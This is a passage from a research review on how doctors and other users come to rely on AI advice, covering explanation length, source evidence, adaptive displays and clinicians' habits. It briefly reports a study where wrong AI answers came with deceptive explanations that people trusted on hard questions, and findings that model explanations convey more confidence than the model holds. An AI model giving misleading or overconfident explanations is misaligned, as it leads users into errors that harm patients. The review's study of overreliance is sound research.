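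An explanation can shorten the doctor's check of the AI's answer, and it can make that check more or less likely to expose an error. If it makes a wrong answer convincing, the doctor may accept it. A longer explanation could then take more time to read and also make the doctor less likely to catch the error.

### Longer explanations and stronger belief

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in a language model's answer. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia. Participants saw a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers also extracted each model's internal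 confidence, which participants did not see.

In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. Their internal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. The internal scores therefore contained information about the models' errors that people could not recover from the explanations.

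In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of expressed confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with long reasons, short reasons or none. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People believed answers with short reasons more than answers with none, and answers with long reasons most. But long reasons did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long reasons and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference.

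These participants had little way to check what they read. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A doctor who reads an explanation of a suspected embolism knows much more about the subject and can examine the patient. The finding that longer explanations persuade people without informing them is therefore strongest for people who cannot judge the content.

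Steyvers and colleagues also examined whether the wording could convey the model's confidence. They used a simple rule, in which p is the internal confidence and θ₁ and θ₂ are two cut-offs:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

The evidence for this rule comes from a reanalysis of the second experiment, where the wording had varied independently of the model's confidence. The reanalysis included only the responses in which the two happened to match. In those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better than with the usual explanations.

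Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because people believed an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", and the rule attaches that phrase to answers that are more often wrong. The simulation cannot show how people would react to a system that always chose its words this way. They might learn to take the phrase more seriously or stop noticing it. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. As in the income experiment, people could better recognise doubtful advice but had nothing better to replace it with.

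Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanation can convey more confidence than the model has internally. First, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Second, a model writes its explanation after its answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. If either is correct, asking for a longer explanation of a wrong answer may mostly produce a longer argument for it.

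### Evidence that the user can inspect

A display can also show the material the AI based its advice on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two source documents that participants could click to open. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was often wrong.

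One group read reasons for the verdict. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, the explanation cited a passage stating that a windmill on a good site could generate that much in three years or less. A second group read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as which phrases in the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

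| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, how confident they were in their decisions or how much they trusted the system. But people who received reasons opened fewer documents and made decisions of about the same quality, which suggests that the reasons saved them some work.

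People also checked far more than in earlier studies that provided links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues cite one in which participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. We would expect this if people check more when checking takes less effort, since the evidence was one click away on the same screen. However, this compares different experiments, and these participants had little else to do.

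Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because every group had the documents. In their pilot study, when people were asked whether each claim was true, several concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. If the evidence is short and easy to read, solving the case alone may take no more effort than checking the advice.

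Evidence can also come from the question itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, who competed with help from 16 AI agents. For each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with the 78% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. The question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, which makes such a result more likely.

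When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows the atomic numbers of boron (5) and fluorine (9) can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team kept its own answer of nitrogen, which the other agent had also given. In another round, one agent agreed with the players' first answer at 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer at 80%. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

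The 12% figure is a correlation, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. Agents that quoted the question may also have been better at answering it. Explanations seemed to play a small part in most decisions. An annotator who reviewed recordings of the teams' discussions judged that players relied on agreement between the agents in 55% of their revisions, on their own knowledge in 35% and on an explanation in only 4%. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer more than 60% of the time.

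Players did not always recognise good evidence. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and found that the best predictor of a correct answer was how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model. The players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations and how closely it resembled the question. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment, where the researchers had removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Quotations and numbers might therefore make a wrong answer harder to reject.

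### Explanations that are themselves wrong

Checking becomes harder when the explanation does not match the way the AI reached its answer. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which also includes the fact-checking experiment, Sun (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, the screen might attribute the diagnosis of embolism to low blood oxygen when the model had responded to the type of scanner. A doctor who confirmed the oxygen reading would then have checked the wrong thing.

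An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some participants received explanations in words and others example pictures, and some of the explanations in both groups were incorrect. The incorrect explanations affected people's reliance on the AI and the accuracy of their joint decisions. Each added sentence can introduce another error, and a doctor who spots one may reject a correct diagnosis.

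### This case or the whole model

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared local explanations, which cover a single case, with what they call model-centric explanations, which cover the model's general logic. They reanalysed data from two online experiments, in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. Participants saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and one type of explanation. The local explanations showed how much each fact about the applicant had contributed to the recommendation. The model-centric ones used rules or summaries of how the model behaved.

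Their first analysis covered 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right. The coefficients they report imply the following rates of correct decisions.

| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Local explanations appear to help at both levels of confidence. But when the AI is right and there are only two options, deciding correctly means agreeing with the AI, so the explanations may only have made people more compliant. The effect of confidence is also hard to interpret, because the cases where the model was more confident may have been easier for people too.

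Results were mixed in the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the more important test. Cau and Spano examined 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Local explanations reduced overreliance among participants with a low need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking) and increased it among those with a high one. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's text and table differ. In the text, overreliance falls from 28% to 11% in the first group and rises from 17% to 24% in the second. The coefficients in the table imply much higher rates for the hiring task, with a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The directions agree, but the result needs repeating because it comes from so few decisions and only just reached statistical significance.

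*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the same researchers' original report on the loan experiment, gives further reason for caution. It covered all 288 participants and more types of explanation, and found that local lists of factors did not make people more accurate than other kinds of AI help. Accuracy also did not differ between people with a high and a low need for cognition. The type that did improve accuracy was the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the AI to decide otherwise, such as a higher income, but participants found these explanations harder to understand.

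The comparison of scope has another weakness. In the loan experiment, the model-centric explanations were rules produced by Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient for one prediction. These rules therefore also explain a single case, so the loan experiment's half of the data may reflect the difference between rules and lists of factors more than a difference in scope.

### Explanations compared with other aids

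A designer with limited space on the screen may have to choose between an explanation and something else. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six aids in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. They assigned 18 people to each aid:

- a written explanation
- a visual explanation
- the AI's confidence next to the user's own
- a request for the user's feedback
- questions from the AI that prompted the user to reflect
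- a chart of how well the AI and the user had done so far

Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times, first alone, then with the AI's advice and finally with the assigned aid as well.

The AI's suggestions were right in 1,674 of 2,160 cases. People gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 94 of 203 cases (46%) and corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 200 of 481 (42%). They showed little ability to tell good advice from bad, so an aid had plenty of room to help.

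Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which aids made decisions more accurate. In the abstract, they credit the confidence display, the written explanation and the performance chart. In the results section, they credit the confidence display and the visual explanation, and describe the chart's effect as borderline. Only the confidence display appears in both lists. It also had one of the two lowest scores on their measure of how much information the user had to process. The AI's questions had the highest score and did not improve accuracy.

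This fits the idea that an aid should demand little effort, but the evidence is weak. Groups of 18 are too small to rank six aids. The researchers also compared each group's answers with its own earlier ones, so a significant gain in one group and none in another does not show that the first aid was better. Some of the gain may have come from participants seeing the question a third time.

### Why the results conflict

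Confidence appeared more useful than explanations in the meal-planning experiment, but the quiz teams were better off ignoring it. When players relied on confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52% of the time. Different developers had built the agents, so a score of 90% from one might mean the same as 70% from another. An explanation that quotes the question avoids this problem because players can judge it without knowing how the agent usually expresses confidence.

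The studies also conflict on whether longer explanations are more persuasive. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's belief in the AI's answers, but people in the fact-checking experiment used the AI's verdict about as often with several paragraphs of reasons as with one sentence. This may be because only the fact-checkers had source documents to check the reasons against. The measures also differed. A reader whose estimate rises from 60% to 70% has become more convinced, but she may still make the same choice when she has only two options. The fact-checkers could also choose "do more research" without penalty, whereas a doctor who orders more tests delays treatment and may expose the patient to radiation.

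Across these experiments, explanations seemed most helpful when people could compare them with something in front of them, such as the wording of a quiz question. This is consistent with the argument about the effort of checking, but it doesn't test it directly, because the quiz and fact-checking studies did not vary the difficulty of checking while keeping everything else the same. People's ability to check also depends on the case, and on hard tasks an explanation may mislead them.

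### Shown automatically or on request

Showing explanations only on request keeps the screen clear and saves reading time for users who do not need them. But as with any adaptable display, the user must recognise when she needs help. Cau and Spano let participants in a hiring experiment request explanations, and found that no type significantly reduced overreliance.

Users' trust in the AI may affect whether they ask to see evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the source documents less often (−0.29). These correlations are small, and checking could also affect trust, because someone who opens the documents and finds a mistake has reason to trust the AI less. But if trust does reduce checking, the doctors who press a "show evidence" button will mostly be those who already have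 doubts. Some adaptive displays try to avoid this by estimating the user's trust and explaining the advice only when that trust is unusually high or low.

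## Adapting to the difficulty of the task

An adaptive display can also respond to the case, for example by giving the doctor more help when a diagnosis is hard. The right display depends on whether the diagnosis is hard for the doctor, hard for the AI, or dangerous to get wrong.

### Hard for whom?

A case is hard for the doctor if she would often get similar cases wrong on her own, and hard for the AI if it often gets them wrong. Some cases are hard for only one of them. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier", because AI fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give the example of systems that miscount the letters in a common word but can summarise large amounts of text. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues measured each question's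 difficulty separately for people and for AI. They expected people to struggle with exact facts and with links between subjects, and AI to struggle with cultural references and indirect clues.

The table gives one reasonable display for each combination. The entries follow from the goal of appropriate reliance, not from an experiment.

| | Easy for the AI | Hard for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the doctor | Show the advice in one line, or only when it differs from her answer. | Ask for her answer first. Then show the advice with its low confidence, or leave it out. |
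| Hard for the doctor | Show the advice at once, with its confidence and evidence she can check. | Do not push a single answer. List the diagnoses that remain possible and suggest another test or a second opinion. |

The harm a mistake could cause is separate from the difficulty of the task. A case of chest pain may be easy for both the doctor and the AI, but a rare error could kill the patient, so a hospital might still want the doctor to commit to her own answer before seeing the AI's.

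Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often ignore task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance. A display that helps people with hard cases but distracts them from easy ones could then appear to have no effect.

### Following whoever is more likely to be right

Correctness likelihood is the estimated chance that the person, or the AI, is right on a given case. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the best rule is to follow whichever has the higher correctness likelihood.

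Suppose the AI is 70% likely to be right about a case and the doctor is 85% likely to be right. If they disagree, she should keep her own answer. If she were only 50% likely to be right, she should switch to the AI's answer. A display of the AI's confidence would show 70% both times, although the right choice is different.

Unequal costs can reverse either choice. Let p be the chance that the patient has an embolism. The doctor should order a scan when:

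p × cost of a missed embolism > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the AI suggests an embolism, but the doctor is 85% confident there is none. By her judgement alone, the probability of an embolism, p, is 0.15. If a missed embolism and an unnecessary scan are equally bad, she should not order the scan, because 0.15 is less than 0.85. If a missed embolism is ten times as bad, she should order it even though she is probably right, because 10 × 0.15 is 1.5, which is more than 0.85. The AI's disagreement strengthens the case for the scan, because it makes an embolism more likely than she thought.

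The effect is the opposite when a false alarm is the worse mistake. Suppose the decision is whether to give a drug that dissolves clots but can cause severe bleeding. The AI concludes that the patient has an embolism, with a 0.70 likelihood of being right, and the doctor concludes that the patient does not, with a 0.50 likelihood of being right. If both mistakes were equally bad, she should follow the AI and give the drug. If giving it wrongly is three times as bad as withholding it wrongly, the expected harm of giving it is 0.30 × 3 = 0.90, compared with 0.70 for withholding it, so she should withhold it and investigate further. A display that only compares likelihoods would give the wrong advice in both examples. The hospital would also have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

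### Estimating the person's chance of being right

The system can use the AI's confidence to estimate how likely the AI is to be correct, if that confidence is calibrated. It is harder to estimate how likely the doctor is to be correct. The system could ask how sure she is, but in a small study, Ma, Lei and colleagues (*Who Should I Trust*, 2023) found that people's stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They instead estimated a person's likelihood of being correct from similar past cases, using the same kind of income-prediction task as Zhang and colleagues.

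Their method has four steps:

1. The person judges 20 cases without help.
2. The system fits a decision tree to those answers and turns it into if-then rules, such as "if the person is over 40 and has a degree, answer 'more than $50,000'".
3. The person edits any rules that do not match how she decides.
4. For a new case, the system finds the 10 most similar past cases with known outcomes. It uses the rules to predict what she would have answered in each and checks how many of those answers would have been right.

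The fourth step is needed because she has judged only 20 cases herself, and few of them will resemble the new one. The system gives closer cases more weight:

likelihood = (1/N) × Σ [w_i × c_i + (1 − w_i) × 0.5], with w_i = 2 / (2 + d_i)

N is the number of similar cases, here 10. For each case, c_i is 1 if the predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and d_i is its distance from the new case. An identical case has a distance of 0 and counts fully, while a very distant one is treated as if the prediction had a 50% chance of being right. If the rules give the right answer in 8 of 10 identical cases, the estimate is 0.80. If all 10 are instead at a distance of 2, each case has a weight of 0.5 and the estimate falls to 0.65.

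A drawback of this caution is that the formula pulls the person's figure towards 0.5 on unusual cases but doesn't do the same to the AI's confidence. Someone who is right 80% of the time could therefore be rated below an AI with a confidence of 0.70 only because the system has no close matches.

In a check with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 81% of participants' answers to 20 new cases. The unedited rules did almost as well, at 78%. Ma and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Comparing the person's and the AI's likelihoods of being correct identified which was right in 76% of these cases, while a simpler rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 0.7 did so in 67%.

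### Three ways to use the estimate

Ma and colleagues built three displays from this comparison:

- **Direct display** shows both likelihoods on gauges, with a sentence stating which is higher.
- **Adaptive workflow** changes the order. If the person is more likely to be right, she answers before she sees the advice. If the AI is, she sees the advice immediately.
- **Adaptive recommendation** always shows an explanation but hides the AI's answer when the person is more likely to be right.

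The adaptive workflow deliberately uses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer people see. It shows the AI's answer first only when that answer is the better anchor.

The main experiment had 289 participants in five groups. Each person judged 20 cases without help, edited their rules, and then judged 20 more, of which the AI got 70% right.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
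|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% |

People using each of the three new displays did better than the AI alone and people without AI, but the improvement was small. The adaptive workflow led to about one more correct answer in 20 than the confidence display, and it was the only one of the three with a statistically significant lead (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for each of the others).

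The new displays helped because participants who saw them followed the AI's wrong advice less often. Agreement with correct advice did not change significantly. People working alone already gave the same answer as the AI in 80% of the cases where it was right, so better reliance on the AI could add little in those cases.

Participants found the direct display and the adaptive workflow more complex than the confidence display. Of those who saw the direct display, 23% doubted the system's estimate of their ability and 25% ignored it. The adaptive recommendation often left out the AI's answer, so some people got used to working without it, and they did worse than the confidence group when the AI was right but had low confidence.

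If the system underestimates a doctor, the adaptive workflow will show her a wrong answer first in a case she would have got right. Ma and colleagues warn of this and suggest checking that the estimates are reliable before using them. Their method also relies on five simple facts about each case and on rules that a person can write down. A doctor reading a scan could not easily describe her judgement that way.

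### When the hard cases are hard for both

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people and the AI were about equally accurate. Choosing between them helps less when the AI is much better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study with the language model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants. The tasks included science questions, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time.

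The researchers calibrated both confidence figures and tried several rules for choosing between the two answers. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, which is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have gained about 9 points. The AI's confidence was also of little use for identifying those questions, and on the deception tasks it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

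Xu and colleagues then looked at the 122 questions on which the AI had the lowest confidence for each type of task. People alone got 28.4% of these right and the AI got 37.7%, so a display that adapted only to the AI's difficulty would hand the questions to the less accurate of the two. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. Most of this gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

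These participants were not experts, and a specialist might do much better on the cases an AI gets wrong. In conversations that might involve deception, people were better at detecting social manipulation, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. A system could therefore learn which kinds of cases people handle better, instead of relying on a general confidence figure.

### Learning where the AI is weak

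Without such a system, users have to work out for themselves which tasks are hard for the AI. They might guess that these are the tasks people find hard, in which case an error on an easy task should especially damage the AI's reputation. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams.

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, but this difference was not significant.

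Anthis and colleagues conclude that people did not seem averse to an AI with an unusual pattern of errors. However, the average bid is a weak test of whether people learned the pattern. Someone who saw the AI fail on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, but their average bid could match that of someone who had learned the opposite.

### Explanations on hard tasks

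*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which adding an explanation helped with one kind of hard task but not with another. A designer who knows only that a case is hard for the doctor therefore may not know whether an explanation will help.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

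| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. AI help also improved accuracy in a second experiment, with 100 people and an AI that was right on 60% of the puzzles. People working alone scored 24.6%, and those with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the bare answer, explanations, heatmaps and probabilities.

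Cohen and colleagues also used the answers of the group that saw probabilities to calculate afterwards how a simple adaptive rule would have performed. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with the group's 60.5%, but nobody has yet used the rule in a real decision.

The third experiment used logic questions from the US law school admission test, with 80 new participants and an AI that was again right 60% of the time. This time, people who saw explanations written by a language model did much better, scoring 72.5% compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They accepted more of the AI's right advice and corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5%.

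One plausible reason is that a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. But the experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so the quality of the explanations may also have mattered.

An explanation that a user cannot check may also be false. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI's answers to exam questions on a seven-point scale. Correct answers came with honest explanations, and wrong answers came with deceptive ones. On easy questions, people trusted the deceptive explanations much less than the honest ones (3.69 against 4.98). On hard questions, they trusted the deceptive explanations slightly more than the honest ones. Trust in deceptive explanations was about the same on medium questions (4.79) as on hard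 ones (4.73), so people seem to become vulnerable to deceptive explanations well before questions become extremely difficult. The study measured trust, not decisions, and its participants were not professionals working in their own field.

A display that explains more as cases get harder gives a doctor the most explanation when she is least able to check it. She can compare an explanation of an easy case with what she already knows, but she hardly needs it. She wants an explanation of a hard case because she lacks that knowledge, which also makes her less able to notice when the explanation is wrong. If the case is hard for the AI too, its advice is also more likely to be wrong.

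Still, a hard question can have an answer that is easy to check. The law school questions were difficult, and people used the explanations well. A display could therefore adapt to how easily the doctor can check the AI's reasons, as well as to how hard the diagnosis is. If the AI flags a possible embolism because of a visible blockage on a scan, the display can show her the blockage. If it relies on a faint pattern across fifty blood measurements, a longer explanation gives her little she can check. It would be more useful to suggest a scan that could confirm or rule out the diagnosis.

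## Adapting to the user's experience and habits

How easily a doctor can check an explanation depends on what she already knows, so two doctors may need different displays for the same patient. Job title and years of service may not show which display a doctor needs, because "experience" can mean at least four things, and a person can have one without the others. A senior surgeon who covers the emergency department knows a lot of medicine but may rarely diagnose blood clots in the lung. She may also be new to the AI, and she may already tend to accept whatever it suggests.

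| Kind of experience | How a hospital could find out | What the display might change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Training and job title | The vocabulary and the amount of background in an explanation |
| Skill on this task | Accuracy on similar past cases | Whether she answers before or after she sees the advice |
| Familiarity with this AI | Number of cases she has handled with it | Notes on what its confidence figures mean and where it tends to fail |
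| Habit of following or ignoring advice | How often she follows wrong advice or rejects right advice | Whether to hold back doubtful advice or draw attention to good advice |

The last column lists plausible options, and researchers have tested only some of them.

### Guidance that helps novices and burdens experts

The usual argument for showing experts less comes from research on teaching. In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps novices stops helping, or does harm, as learners gain knowledge. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviewed this research and explained the effect by the limits of working memory. Novices need the guidance because they lack the knowledge it contains, but experts already have that knowledge, so reading the guidance only takes their attention away from the problem.

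Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428.

These results do not transfer directly to a doctor using an AI, because the studies measured how much people learned, whereas the doctor needs to make a good decision about her patient. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* also points out that "expertise" in this research refers to knowledge of a specific task. That is closer to the second row of the table than to professional seniority.

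Studies of AI advice give stronger evidence that explanations help novices than that they hinder experts. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on decisions in tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance, particularly for novices. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of digital shopping advisers, novices preferred product descriptions that explained the technical terms. Experts rated all the versions about the same, although the researchers had expected the extra text to bother them. The text was short, so experts may have skimmed it. The researchers recommend giving everyone the same display, including the extra information. However, they measured opinions of the display, and experts who don't mind an explanation may still lose time reading it.

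Some evidence hints that explanations can hinder experts. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who teamed up with a software agent scored 125 on average without explanations (14 participants) and 114 with them (24 participants), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The researchers suggest that experienced users quickly learn how the agent behaves, and that explanations may then disrupt this learned understanding. If so, familiarity with the AI would be the reason to show less. Healthcare workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) also described detailed explanations as friction for experts, while trainees found short outputs insufficient and wanted the reasoning spelled out.

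### Dermatologists who rarely changed their answers

A habit of ignoring advice can do more harm than a badly chosen explanation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, most of them recruited through the German professional association. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After rating each image, the doctor saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images, chosen at random. The AI gave no reasons, and the extremity of its ratings varied at random, so an extreme rating was no more likely to be right than a moderate one.

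Doctors kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (85.6%) where it was right and the AI was wrong, but corrected it in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10.0%) where it was wrong and the AI was right. Their relative self-reliance was therefore high and their relative AI reliance very low. About 64% of the doctors' first answers and 65% of their final ones were right, compared with 79% of the AI's answers.

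The doctors usually kept their own answers whether the advice was good or bad, so the high figure for self-reliance does not by itself show that they could spot bad advice. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 14.4% of cases, slightly more often than they corrected a wrong answer after right advice. Küper and colleagues conclude that the doctors could distinguish good advice from bad, because on average they moved the slider slightly further towards right advice. The scoring may explain part of the conflict between these two findings. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a doctor could lose a right answer by becoming unsure, but a doctor starting on the wrong side had to move past the whole middle band to gain one.

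The dermatologists resisted wrong advice more and accepted right advice less than lay people who matched paintings to art periods in an earlier study by Küper and Krämer (2024). The lay participants in Chen and colleagues' meal-planning experiment also changed their answers much more often than the dermatologists, whether the advice was right or wrong. Küper and colleagues attribute the difference to the doctors' expertise, the higher stakes of medical decisions and lower trust in the AI. The tasks differed too much to separate these causes.

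A more cautious display would do little for users like these dermatologists. Even a perfect warning could have saved only the 82 right answers they gave up (1.5% of all cases), while they rejected right advice in 1,245 cases (23%). If they had switched to the advice in a random half of all disagreements, they would have scored about 71.5%.

It is less clear what would make such doctors more open to good advice. Küper and colleagues suggest explanations, but they also cite a study by Chanda and colleagues in which explanations did not make clinicians more accurate than the AI's advice alone did. Raising trust may not be enough either, since the dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice. Another option is to show doctors how their accuracy compares with the AI's. The dermatologists knew the AI's accuracy but had no figure for their own during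 the task. The result may also exaggerate their reluctance, because unpaid volunteers in an online survey had little reason to spend time on a second look.

Years of experience would have been a poor basis for adapting this display. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less, but they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among doctors with up to five years' experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among the rest. A display that gave senior doctors less help would have done so even though they were about as likely to be wrong as their junior colleagues.

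### Residents who became more confident

Trainees' confidence can change even when their answers do not. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. The residents rated 223 breasts on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and stated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, with their earlier ratings and a commercial AI system's output.

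Across 2,230 readings, the residents changed their classification in 9.7% and their confidence in 19.2%. The 9.7% is not comparable with the dermatologists' 10%, which has a different denominator. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings only the confidence changed, and in 83% of these the residents said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. In only 18 readings did they say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed.

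The residents' confidence rose more than their accuracy. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Of the 216 changed classifications, 131 moved closer to the experts' rating and 80 (37%) moved further away. The residents improved more on the most important cases, recognising 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, up from 72%, without raising more false alarms.

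Cîrlig and colleagues had no control group that read the images twice without the AI, so some of the added confidence could have come from seeing the images again or from another month of training. The residents could also see their earlier ratings, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. The study used expert opinion as its reference for comparison and did not use biopsy results to establish who had cancer.

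The residents had similar training but different habits. One changed 4.9% of classifications and another 13.9%. One raised 14 ratings and lowered 2, while another raised 7 and lowered 23. Residents also made more changes when they were unsure, changing something in 77% of the readings where their initial confidence was 1, compared with 5% where it was 5. So how closely a resident follows the AI may vary from one image to the next.

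### Probe questions

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to measure a person's habit directly and adapt the display to it. Online participants played doctors who treated as many sick aliens as they could in a 20-minute shift. For each alien, the screen listed symptoms and rules that linked them to medicines, so the task needed logic but no medical knowledge. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended a medicine and showed one step of the reasoning. Its recommendation was the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70.

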